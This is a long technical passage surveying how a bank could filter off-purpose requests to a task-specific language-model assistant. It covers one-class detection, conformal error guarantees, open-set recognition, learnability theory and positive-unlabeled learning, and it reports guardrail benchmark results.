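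### Why high likelihood is not enough

A more direct approach is to train a generative model on permitted inputs and refuse inputs that are improbable under it. Many such models assign each input a likelihood, which is its probability or density under the model. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that using likelihood as the test can fail badly. Three families of image models, trained on photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses, gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of image they were trained on. The same happened with other pairs of datasets, including models trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits.

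The simplicity of the foreign data is part of the explanation. The 2018 paper traced the effect in one family of models to the averages and variances of the two collections and to the curvature of the model. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) observes that the failure is most likely when the foreign data are in some sense simpler than the training data. Something similar could happen with text, because a language model computes the likelihood of a message by multiplying one probability per word or word fragment. A short, bland request for a poem could easily score higher than a customer's long account of a disputed card payment.

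Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues gave a different account in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin, because nearly all real sequences have about 600 heads. Similarly, typical examples of high-dimensional data need not lie where the density is highest. The researchers therefore proposed checking whether likelihoods are close to the usual values for training data, so an input can look suspicious because it is too probable. Their test caught the foreign data in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

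*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) concluded that plain likelihood was a poor indicator of foreign images, and Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) judge in *Trust The Typical* that later remedies reduce the problem but still struggle in high dimensions. One remedy for text divides the likelihood under a fine-tuned language model by the likelihood under the original model. In the terms of Steinwart and colleagues, this replaces the uniform reference with the original model's distribution over text. That is a much better guess about off-purpose requests, but it is still a guess, and the bank has to run two models.

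### Which error rate a bank can promise

The bank can set its threshold to limit false refusals. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that works with any score.

The bank trains its filter on part of the file and holds out the rest, say 1,000 in-scope requests. Suppose low scores mean unusual requests. When a new request arrives, the bank counts the held-out requests that score as low or lower, adds one, and divides by 1,001. The result is a conformal p-value. The bank refuses the request if the p-value is at most 0.01, which here means that no more than nine held-out requests score as low or lower. If the new request is in scope, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the bank refuses it with probability 10/1,001, or just under 1 percent. Ties between scores can only make refusal rarer.

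The guarantee requires the held-out requests and the new one to be exchangeable, as *ConfHit* (2026) restates, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source qualify, but a bank that calibrates on last year's letters may refuse far more than 1 percent of chat customers. The rate is also an average over all permitted requests. If 2 percent of customers write in halting English, the filter could refuse half of them and nobody else, and still meet its 1 percent target.

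The rate of false refusals also depends on which held-out sample a company happens to draw. Bates and colleagues stress that the basic guarantee holds on average over samples, while a company usually has just one. With 1,000 held-out requests and a target of 1 percent, the true rate will lie between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent for 95 percent of samples. They also construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of the companies using them, though these sometimes catch fewer outliers.

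The procedure does not place a similar limit on false acceptances. If the bank's score were a random number unrelated to the request, the procedure would still refuse 1 percent of permitted requests, as intended, but it would also accept 99 percent of requests that are not permitted.

To measure how often the filter makes false acceptances, the bank has to test it on off-purpose requests. Suppose the bank tries 300 and the filter stops them all. If the true rate of false acceptance were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The bank can then say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent, but only for requests drawn from the same source as the 300.

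That restriction matters because near requests may be rare in the test. If four in 100 test requests concern banking, as in the CLINC sample, 300 tests include only about 12 near requests. Even if the method stops all 12, the upper limit on the share of near requests that get through is 22 percent, compared with 1 percent overall. The mixture of off-purpose requests can also change as soon as someone finds a new use for the assistant.

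### A guardrail fitted only to acceptable prompts

Ganguly and colleagues built a filter of this kind for language models. It is meant to catch harmful prompts, not to keep an assistant to one task, but it learns only from acceptable prompts. They trained it on about 40,000 of them from three public collections of instructions and questions (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant).

Three embedding models each turn a prompt into a point. For each model, the filter computes four numbers that describe where the prompt lies relative to its neighbors, such as whether it falls within the neighborhood of any safe prompt and how many safe prompts fall within its own. It then fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, a method from 2001, to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts.

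Ganguly and colleagues mainly report how many safe prompts the filter flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the harmful ones. These results are for the version that uses a support vector machine.

| Test collection | Harmful examples | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | offensive posts from social media | 2.0% |
| Davidson | hateful and offensive posts | 3.5% |
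| AdvBench | direct harmful instructions | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | requests for harmful behavior | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | requests for harmful behavior | 58.5% |
| XSTest | unsafe questions worded much like safe ones | 87.6% |

Perspective API, a commercial service for detecting toxic comments, flagged 51.7 percent of safe prompts on OffensEval at the same catch rate as the new filter, although it slightly outperformed the filter on another collection, Civil Comments. Ganguly and colleagues also adapted older one-class and related methods to one of the same embedding models, but these mostly flagged more than 90 percent of safe prompts. The new filter worked well on most tests when trained on only 500 safe prompts, which even a small bank could collect.

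But social media posts differ from chatbot instructions in form as well as content, so the filter's high scores at the top of the table may come partly from recognizing the difference in form. The filter does much worse when the harmful examples are also questions or instructions. On XSTest, it would have to reject most legitimate users to catch 95 percent of the unsafe questions.

The test most like the bank's problem used mathematics problems as the permitted task and subjects such as philosophy, literature and cooking as off-purpose requests. Nearly every method separated the two almost perfectly, including older methods that failed on toxic text. Because these subjects are far from mathematics, the result suggests that the methods could classify the request for a poem correctly, but it doesn't show whether they could do the same for the question about shares. At the other extreme, Ganguly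 and colleagues tried to separate preferred from rejected replies in a collection where the two often differ by a few words and the preferred ones also contain profanity. No method did significantly better than chance.

HILL, a technique that rewrites harmful demands as innocent-looking questions from a student, is an exception to this pattern. The filter caught 95 percent of these questions while flagging only 4.4 percent of safe prompts, although a human reader would find the questions similar to legitimate ones. The rewriting may leave a recognizable style, or the embeddings may still reflect the harmful subject. Either way, nearness depends on the embedding, and people will sometimes misjudge which requests are near.

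The experiment's results are hard to apply to a deployment for two reasons. Some of the 12 numbers depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so a harmful prompt may stand out more among other harmful prompts than it would in ordinary traffic. Setting the 95 percent threshold also requires harmful examples. A bank that has only its file could set the threshold from held-out card questions, but it would then have to accept whatever share of off-purpose requests got through.

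One-class theory therefore predicts that a language model filter fitted only to permitted requests will stop most off-purpose requests that are very different from the permitted ones, but miss many that are similar to them. It also implies that the deployer can promise a rate of false refusals as long as the traffic stays the same, but can't promise a rate of false acceptances.

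## Can a classifier reject kinds of request it has never seen?

One-class methods treat all the permitted questions in the bank's file as one group. If the bank has also labeled them by subject, such as lost cards, forgotten PINs and types of account, a classifier trained on these labels has to learn how the subjects differ, which might help it notice a question about something else. Open-set recognition sorts inputs into known classes and rejects inputs from classes that never appeared in training. The closely related task of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Much of the research on both uses photographs.

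### Why every request ends up in a known class

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the task its first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They start from classifiers that divide a space with a flat boundary. If the boundary separates questions about lost cards from questions about PINs, everything on one side counts as a question about lost cards, however far it is from any example. A poem about autumn would therefore be classified as a question about either lost cards or PINs.

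The region far from all known examples is open space, where a classifier has no good basis for accepting anything. Open space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies there:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts x and 0 otherwise, O is the part of open space that it accepts, and S is a large ball containing O and the positive examples. Suppose the card questions fill a disc of radius 1, and a classifier with a straight boundary accepts half of a surrounding disc of radius 10, including all the card questions. The accepted area is 50π, of which only π is near the examples, so the open space risk is 98 percent.

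Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimizing R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_O measures how much of the space far from the training data the classifier accepts, R_E is the error on the training data, and λ weights that error. Their method adds a second flat boundary on the far side of the class. Because R_O measures space by volume, the definition treats off-purpose requests as evenly spread, as many one-class methods do.

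Neural networks have a similar problem. The last layer gives each known class a score v, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(class j) = e^(v_j) / Σ e^(v_i)

The softmax probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, so one of those classes always has the highest probability. Suppose a question about shares scores 4 for account types, 1 for lost cards and 0 for PINs. The probability of account types is then 94 percent, although the question belongs to none of the three classes.

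### Three ways to add a refusal

The simplest remedy is to refuse a request if the highest probability the classifier gives any class is below a threshold. This catches requests with uncertain classifications, but the question about shares would pass any threshold below 94 percent. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) distinguish rejecting uncertain predictions, as this method does, from rejecting unknown classes.

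Their alternative, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class to the network without training on examples of it. For each known class, it averages the score vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances between those examples and their average. For a new request, this distribution gives the probability that the request is too far away to belong to the class. OpenMax turns these probabilities into a weight ω between 0 and 1 for each of the highest-scoring classes, multiplies the class's score by ω, and adds the amount removed to the score of the unknown class.

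If the question about shares is so unlike typical questions about account types that ω is 0.1, the score for account types falls from 4 to 0.4 and the unknown class gets the remaining 3.6. With the other scores unchanged, the unknown class has a probability of 88 percent, so the assistant refuses.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained to recognize 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test had 50,000 photographs from these categories, 15,000 from 360 other categories, and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool networks. OpenMax classified 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax threshold did, and it was especially good at rejecting the artificial images. But Bendale and Boult warn that OpenMax may fail to reject an unfamiliar kind of shark if its scores are too similar to those of known sharks. In the same way,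 a bank's classifier might accept a request about shares because it resembles permitted requests about savings.

Other methods measure distance in the embedding that the network computes just before the class scores. A common choice is the Mahalanobis score:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the embedding of x, μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much examples vary around their class averages. A very low score means that the request is far from every class, so the assistant refuses it. Because of Σ, a given distance counts for more in directions where the examples vary little. For instance, a difference of 2 units adds 1 to the squared distance if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but 16 if it is 0.5.

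### Does better sorting mean better refusing?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that ordinary improvements to a classifier can do as much as these special methods. They trained classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and tested whether the classifiers could reject inputs from the rest. On TinyImageNet, the classifiers learned 20 classes and had to reject 180. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random input from a known class scores higher than one from an unknown class, so guessing gives 50 percent. Across the standard datasets and three training methods, accuracy on known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95.

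Much of the field's apparent progress may therefore have come from better classifiers. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 57.7 percent for a plain softmax threshold on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues raised this to 82.7 percent with longer training, more varied training images and similar changes, surpassing the 79.3 percent of the best earlier specialized method. They did slightly better by using the highest raw score instead of the highest probability. Unknown inputs tend to have weaker features, and raw scores preserve that information, while converting them to probabilities can remove it. For example, scores of 14, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0.

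They also tested unknown categories that were similar to the known ones separately from those that were distant in meaning. For a network that knew 1,000 ImageNet categories, AUROC was 78.7 percent on the distant categories and 72.8 percent on the similar ones. With bird species, the figures were 88.3 and 79.3 percent. Raising the number of unknown ImageNet categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. A bank should therefore worry less about the number of kinds of off-purpose request than about how closely some resemble permitted ones.

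Vaze and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers reject well because they are better calibrated, meaning their predictions made with 70 percent confidence are right closer to 70 percent of the time. Low confidence would then be a better warning sign. This explanation is incomplete, because a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on known classes and still be confident about unknown ones.

Later results partly support the correlation between accuracy and the detection of unseen classes. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), accuracy was the factor most closely related to detection, with rank correlations between 0.6 and 0.73, but only between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the models. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that the correlation appears to hold for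 classifiers that combine images and text, but finds no clear correlation for object detectors. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), reducing the training data lowered both accuracy and detection, and detection fell least for images that had least in common with the known classes.

Higher accuracy can also come with worse detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, using 21 detection methods. On average, detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76 percent, the level of the ordinarily trained network, and got worse above that. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found that a network with 93 percent accuracy detected unfamiliar images less well than one with 91 percent.

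A method can get a better detection score without getting better at spotting new classes. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), 71.6 percent of the ViM method's gain came from better separating new classes from images of known classes that the network had misclassified. For the bank, such a gain would mainly prevent false refusals of permitted questions that the classifier had assigned to the wrong subject.

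### What has to be true of the requests

Rejection often works in the experiments, but they don't establish the conditions under which it is guaranteed to work. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies those conditions mathematically. Training examples come from an inside distribution, and test inputs come from a mixture of it and an unknown outside distribution. A learner succeeds if its error approaches the lowest error possible in its hypothesis class as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

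If every pair is possible, no learner succeeds with any nontrivial hypothesis class. One cause is that permitted and unpermitted requests can overlap. Suppose customers type "Can I get a better rate?" about both savings, which is permitted, and loans, which is not. The best response depends on how common each meaning is, and the bank's file contains nothing about the loans.

Even without overlap, learning fails for a class of finite VC dimension if its boundaries can enclose arbitrarily many requests and every request lies outside at least one boundary. Ordinary neural networks of fixed size meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. There are only finitely many messages of limited length, but then the class has to include almost every way of dividing them, which leaves the learner little better off than memorizing the permitted ones.

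Learning requires a condition that Fang and colleagues call compatibility. For each inside distribution, a single boundary in the class must be nearly the best possible for the inside and for every outside that might accompany it. Suppose one boundary rejects questions about shares and another rejects questions about loans, but no boundary rejects both without also rejecting card questions. Training only on card questions gives no way to determine which boundary will be needed. If inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible inside distributions, compatibility is necessary and sufficient for learning.

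Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the learner use any boundary and ask what else it needs. They distinguish uniform learning, where a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, where the learner eventually stops with an accurate boundary but the number of examples it will need can't be known beforehand.

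They prove that even the weaker standard cannot be met if we know only that inside and outside don't overlap. When a share α of the traffic is off-purpose, no learner can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case. This bound is 25 percent if half the traffic is off-purpose. If 2 percent is off-purpose, the bound is 1.96 percent, barely below the 2 percent error from accepting everything.

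Their positive results mostly rely on what they call the maximal zero OOD risk procedure. It considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the file, and accepts a request only if none of the outside distributions in these pairs could produce it. For a sample S,

B(S) = ⋂ supp(D_out)ᶜ, over all pairs (D_in, D_out) with S ⊆ supp(D_in)

where supp(D) is roughly the set of requests that D can produce and the raised c means everything outside that set. Like the closure rule, the procedure never makes a false acceptance, although it can also accept requests that neither source would ever produce.

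Suppose every off-purpose request is more than a distance τ from every permitted one. The learner can then safely accept any request within τ of a known card question.

If the permitted region is bounded, we can calculate how many examples are enough. We can divide the region into K cells so small that no two points in a cell are more than τ apart, so that one example in a cell makes the classifier accept the whole cell. If a cell holds a share p of permitted requests, the probability that it contains none of n examples is (1 − p)^n, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^n to the expected rate of false refusals. That amount is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, so all the cells together add at most K/(en). In two dimensions, 225 cells cover a square 10τ wide, and about 1,700 examples bring the expected rate below 5 percent.

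Halving τ multiplies the number of cells by about four in two dimensions and by about 1,000 in ten. A guarantee against off-purpose requests that are close to permitted ones needs far more examples, because τ must be smaller than the distance to the nearest off-purpose request. In 500 dimensions, the bound is useless unless the permitted requests occupy a much simpler region than the embedding allows.

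Garov and Chaudhuri's main results are as follows.

| What we know about inside and outside | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Possible | Possible if the inside is bounded |
| They don't overlap, and one of them has a smooth density | Possible | Possible if the inside is bounded |
| They don't overlap, and the inside is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
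| They don't overlap, and the inside is convex and has a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even if the inside is bounded |

The convex cases fail for the same reason as the half-planes on a circle: nearly all permitted requests may lie on the edge of the region. Smoothness helps because a density of permitted requests that can't change abruptly has to thin out before it reaches the boundary. This offers some hope for near requests, whose learnability Fang and colleagues left open. But a bank's requests may not meet the smoothness condition, because questions about which accounts exist are common and very close to requests for advice on choosing one.

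### Unusual requests and off-purpose requests

A minimum distance helps only if the learner measures distance in a space that separates the two kinds of request. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's embedding often doesn't separate them. A distance score measures how unusual an input's features are, and a softmax score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, but neither gives the probability that the input belongs to none of those classes.

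In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether it could detect dogs as unfamiliar. The network classified the three trained categories with 95 percent accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing. Telling dogs from cats doesn't help sort airplanes, cats and trucks, so training didn't require the network to learn the difference. A classifier trained only to sort requests about lost cards from requests about PINs may likewise learn nothing that helps it recognize a request about shares as new.

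The softmax threshold can also cause false refusals. Li and colleagues found that networks often had low confidence in their classifications of photographs showing several known objects, and the AUROC for separating these from unfamiliar photographs was only about 60 percent. Similarly, a customer who has lost a card and forgotten its PIN could be refused because the question fits two permitted subjects. Across 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unfamiliar images, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted 66.5 percent of unfamiliar ones on average.

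Li and colleagues tested whether the embeddings lacked the necessary information by training a simple classifier on embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images. It still made errors on the hardest collection, so the embeddings were missing some information. But it beat the methods that used only familiar images, so those methods also failed to use some of the available information. Keeping only the most useful directions in the embedding raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. A bank without off-purpose examples therefore wouldn't know which directions to keep.

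Li and colleagues are right about what the scores measure, but a better score would still need a guess about what is outside. A more promising reply is that a network can learn the missing features before it sees the bank's file. Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pre-training generally improves detection. Of the unfamiliar images most like ImageNet's, 83 percent passed the softmax threshold with a small network trained only on ImageNet, compared with 56 percent with a very large network pre-trained on internet images, so even the larger network was a poor filter.

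Some of the benefit comes from pre-training on the supposedly unseen classes, as Vaze et al. and Li et al. both noticed in their results. This spoils a test of whether a network can recognize something wholly new, but it helps the bank. A language model's pre-training text includes plenty of poems and investment advice, so they are missing only from the bank's file.

Faulty tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one widely used test of near detection wrongly labeled a class from the training data as unknown. Correcting this error raised AUROC from 32.6 to 91.1 percent. The paper presents the finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' criticism, since it also found a gap between detectors with and without access to outside examples.

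### From photographs to requests

In text classification, researchers call this problem out-of-scope intent detection, where an intent is a kind of request, such as reporting a lost card. In 2019, Larson and colleagues released CLINC, a dataset that covers 150 intents. They found that classifiers sorted in-scope requests well but struggled to identify out-of-scope ones. Pre-trained language models also did poorly when Zhang and colleagues tested them on out-of-scope credit-card requests that were closer to the in-scope ones.

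Li and colleagues' test on text is harder to interpret. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It classified 96.3 percent of familiar pairs correctly. Thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar pairs also accepted 95 to 96 percent of pairs based on image captions, and 83 to 88 percent of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. The caption pairs involve the same task in a different style, so a deployer would want the model to accept them, just as a bank would want its assistant to accept a card question written in slang. The Wikipedia pairs are better evidence of a failure because they involve a different task, judging whether a sentence answers a question.

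Even with newer embeddings, requests that resemble permitted ones are still harder to reject. In 2026 tests by Ganguly and colleagues, a filter separated mathematics from cooking almost perfectly but did badly on unsafe questions worded like safe ones.

A language model trained to serve one task will probably reject unseen kinds of request more reliably the farther they are from the permitted task in the model's own representation. Better representations should improve rejection, but near requests should remain harder to reject than far ones. For example, the bank's assistant should decline the request for a poem more reliably than the question about shares.

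## How much do unlabeled requests add?

The bank's unsorted log from a trial version of its assistant contains real off-purpose requests, which its file of answered questions lacks. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning tries to separate two classes using known positives and an unlabeled mixture like this log.

A logged request may lack a label because it is off-purpose or because it is permitted but nobody labeled it, as the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) points out. Most visitors to a bank's assistant ask about things like cards, so a learner that counted the whole log as negative would learn to refuse card questions.

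### Subtracting the permitted requests

Let π be the class prior, the share of the log that is in scope. Suppose a filter accepts a share P of permitted requests, a share N of off-purpose ones and a share U of the log. Since the log is a mixture of the two kinds,

U = πP + (1 − π)N

and therefore

(1 − π)N = U − πP

The bank can measure P on known permitted requests and U on the log. If it also knows π, it can calculate N, the false acceptance rate, without identifying any off-purpose requests.

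If the filter accepts 95 percent of known permitted requests and 88 percent of logged ones, the answer depends on the class prior as follows.

| Share of the log in scope (π) | Permitted requests accepted, as a share of the log (πP) | Left over (U − πP) | False acceptance (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 92% | 87.4% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| 93% | 88.35% | −0.35% | −5% |

If the bank raises its estimate of how much of its log is in scope from 90 to 92 percent, its conclusion about the filter changes from leaky to fairly good. The −5 percent rate in the last row is impossible, so either the prior or one of the measured rates must be wrong. The same two measurements rule out any prior above 88/95, or about 92.6 percent, but they can't narrow it further.

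Sampling error also makes the estimate imprecise, even if the prior is exactly right. In a log of 1,000 requests, the figure of 88 percent has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Dividing by 1 − π, which is 0.1, increases the margin to about 20 points for the false acceptance rate. To reduce this larger margin to two points, the bank would need roughly 100,000 logged requests and a precise value of P.

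*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that the usual performance curves are biased when unlabeled requests from the log are treated as negatives, and that knowing the class prior is enough to correct them.

### Where the class prior could come from

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found a way to estimate the prior when the labeled requests come from the log itself. They worked with a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. They remark that a biologist asked for examples of proteins that don't do this could only answer "all other proteins."

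Their method assumes that every permitted request has the same probability c of receiving a label, whatever it is about. Suppose staff at the bank read through the log and mark one in five of the permitted requests at random, so that c is 0.2. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict which requests carry a mark. For any request x,

probability that x is marked = c × probability that x is permitted

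so dividing the classifier's output by c gives the probability the bank wants. A question about a lost card should get an output near 0.2, which becomes 1. A message that is permitted half the time should get 0.1, which becomes 0.5. If the bank only wants to rank requests from most to least likely to be permitted, it doesn't need c at all.

To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over marked requests held out of training. Dividing the marked share of the log by c gives the prior, which is the share of the log that is in scope. If staff have marked 18 percent of the log and c is 0.2, the prior is 90 percent.

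In a demonstration with artificial data, 20 labeled examples gave an estimate of c of 0.1928, when the true value was 0.2. The resulting classifier was nearly as good as one trained on full labels. But if the bank made the same small error, it would estimate its prior at 93.4 percent, and its estimate of false acceptance would be negative. The estimate of c also assumes that the marked requests are of kinds that are never off-purpose. "Can I get a better rate?" breaks this assumption if customers ask it about both savings and loans. Such requests pull the average below c, so the estimated prior is too high.

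But the bank's file comes from its call center, and its log comes from a chat window. Elkan and Noto cite a proof that the prior can't be identified when the two collections are separate, as they are here. Some of the traffic in the log that looks permitted could always be off-purpose.

Extra assumptions can make the estimate possible, such as assuming that some kind of request is always permitted. Suppose lost cards make up 30 percent of the file and 27 percent of the log, and nobody ever asks an off-purpose question about a lost card. The prior is then 27/30, or 90 percent. But people with lost cards may be more inclined to phone. If that raised lost cards to 40 percent of the file, the same calculation would give 67.5 percent.

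The bank could also have someone sort a random sample of the log by hand. With 300 requests, the estimate of the off-purpose share would have a margin of about 3.4 points, which is still too wide for the subtraction in the table. But the sample would contain about 30 real off-purpose requests, which the bank could use to test the filter directly.

### Training tolerates a wrong prior

The prior matters much less for training the filter than for measuring it. As du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama showed in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014), a learner can calculate its overall error from positives and the log alone:

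overall error = π(1 − P) + U − πP

The first term counts false refusals, and the rest is the subtraction described earlier. If the learner uses an estimate π̂ of the prior π, the formula gives false refusals a weight of 2π̂ − π instead of π, while false acceptances keep their correct weight of 1 − π. For example, if the true prior is 90 percent and the bank assumes 92 percent, false refusals get a weight of 0.94 instead of 0.90. That would hardly move the boundary, although the same mistake changed the measured rate of false acceptance from 25 to 7.5 percent.

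This tolerance for error in the estimated prior disappears if the estimate is half the true prior or less, because false refusals then carry no penalty and the learner does best by refusing every request. It also shrinks if the bank considers a false acceptance worse than a false refusal. If the bank counted each false acceptance as nine errors, the same two-point mistake would give false refusals a weight of 1.10 instead of 0.90. Overall error rate is also a lenient measure, since a filter that accepts every request is wrong only 10 percent of the time.

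Du Plessis and colleagues also found that some common training penalties lead to a filter that accepts everything. A learner can't directly minimize its number of errors, so it minimizes a smoother penalty instead. If that penalty is the hinge loss, their formula adds an extra penalty for permitted requests even when the learner classifies them correctly, and the extra penalty grows with π. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits with a prior of 90 percent. With the hinge loss, the learner misclassified nearly 10 percent of examples for every pair, as it would by accepting everything. With a different loss that avoids the extra penalty, error rates ranged from 1.4 to 8.9 percent.

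### The negative error rate returns

Because of the subtraction, a large neural network can get a negative error by memorizing the file. If it accepts every request in the file and refuses everything in the log, P is 1 and U is 0, so at a prior of 90 percent the formula gives an overall error of −90 percent. Training pushes the network toward this result, even though a real error rate can't be negative and the network would turn away nearly every customer.

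Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, stop the reward at zero. Their learner minimizes

πA + max(0, U − πP)

where A is the average penalty for refusing known permitted requests, and U and P are now average penalties for accepting requests from the log and the file. The learner checks this on small batches of data. When the second term falls below zero for a batch, it takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorizing.

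In one test, a network was trained to tell even digits from odd ones using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. Without the correction, its estimated error fell below zero while its real error on new digits rose. With the correction, it was more accurate than both the uncorrected network and an ordinary one trained on 100 labeled even digits and 50 labeled odd ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) get similar or slightly better accuracy in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* by replacing the maximum with an absolute value, so that a negative estimate counts as an error of the same size.

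Kiryo and colleagues also discuss when a log is worth more than labeled negatives. Theory gives PU learning a tighter error bound than ordinary learning if

π/√n₊ + 1/√n_log < (1 − π)/√n₋

where n₊, n_log and n₋ are the numbers of known permitted, logged and labeled off-purpose requests. Suppose the bank has 10,000 known permitted requests and 100,000 logged ones, and 90 percent of the log is in scope. The log then wins only against 67 labeled negatives or fewer. This compares bounds, not measured performance, and it assumes that the labeled negatives are a random sample of off-purpose traffic, which they rarely are.

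### Choosing the boundary that covers the least of the log

A learner doesn't always need the class prior. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) analyzes a rule that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2002. The rule considers only boundaries that accept every request in the file and picks the one that accepts the fewest logged requests.

This solves the problem of the assistant that handles either cards and loans or cards and investments, when the file contains only card questions. Suppose the log is 60 percent cards, 35 percent investments and 5 percent loans. The rule picks cards and loans. If the assistant actually handled cards and investments, investments would make up 35/95 of permitted requests, and a file of 20 questions would have about a one in 10,000 chance of containing none. The rule is therefore wrong only if the file is a very unusual sample.

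The rule works for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the true boundary is in the class and the file is a random sample of permitted traffic. This includes the class of half-planes, which nobody can learn from positive examples alone. For VC dimension d and error ε, the rule needs a number of requests from each of the file and the log that grows roughly as d/ε. Flat boundaries in a 500-dimensional embedding have a VC dimension of 501, so an error of 5 percent requires roughly 10,000 requests from each, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

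Mansouri and Ben-David proved that no learner can succeed with far fewer positive examples. The number of logged requests a learner needs depends on another property of the class, which they call the claw number. It is the largest h for which there are arbitrarily large sets of points where the class can exclude any h points and accept the rest. Given any number of points on a circle, a half-plane can exclude any one of them and accept the rest, so the class of half-planes has a claw number of at least one. A learner can learn a class from positive examples alone exactly when the class's claw number is zero.

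The guarantee is much weaker when no boundary in the class is perfect and the prior is unknown. If a is the share of traffic that is in scope, the best a learner can promise is an error of about

max(a, 1 − a) / min(a, 1 − a)

times that of the best boundary in the class. At a = 0.9 the factor is 9. A bank whose best available boundary made 1 percent of errors could be sure only of getting below about 9 percent, barely better than accepting everything.

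No method can lower this factor. For example, every customer might type the same message, "Can I get a better rate?", and it might be permitted either 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time. The file and the log would contain only this message in both cases, so the bank couldn't use them to work out which case it is in. Whether the bank accepts or refuses the message, it would be wrong 90 percent of the time in one of the two cases, and the opposite answer would be wrong only 10 percent of the time in that case.

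This is an extreme example, and even a rough estimate of the prior lowers the factor a great deal. If the true prior were 90 percent and the bank assumed 80, the factor would fall from 9 to about 1.3 by Mansouri and Ben-David's formula. If the bank assumed 92 percent, it would fall to 1.04.

### When the file is a biased sample

The rule, the subtraction and Elkan and Noto's method all assume that the file is a random sample of permitted requests. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) observes that most such data suffer from selection bias, because people tend to label the cases that are easy to obtain or obviously positive. Bank staff would probably do the same, marking the questions about lost cards and skipping the one about which savings account to choose.

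Elkan and Noto's division then gives the wrong probability. Suppose card and savings questions are both permitted, but staff mark one in five card questions and only one in 50 savings questions. The classifier learns to output 0.02 for a savings question. Dividing by 0.2 gives a 10 percent probability that the question is permitted, so the filter refuses it.

If the bank knew how likely each request was to be marked, it could correct for those probabilities, but it usually doesn't know them. Bekker and colleagues found that classifiers improve if training accounts for selection bias, even when nobody knows how the selection worked. *Learning from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data via Threshold Calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating all these probabilities by making a weaker assumption about them than several earlier methods and adjusting the threshold.

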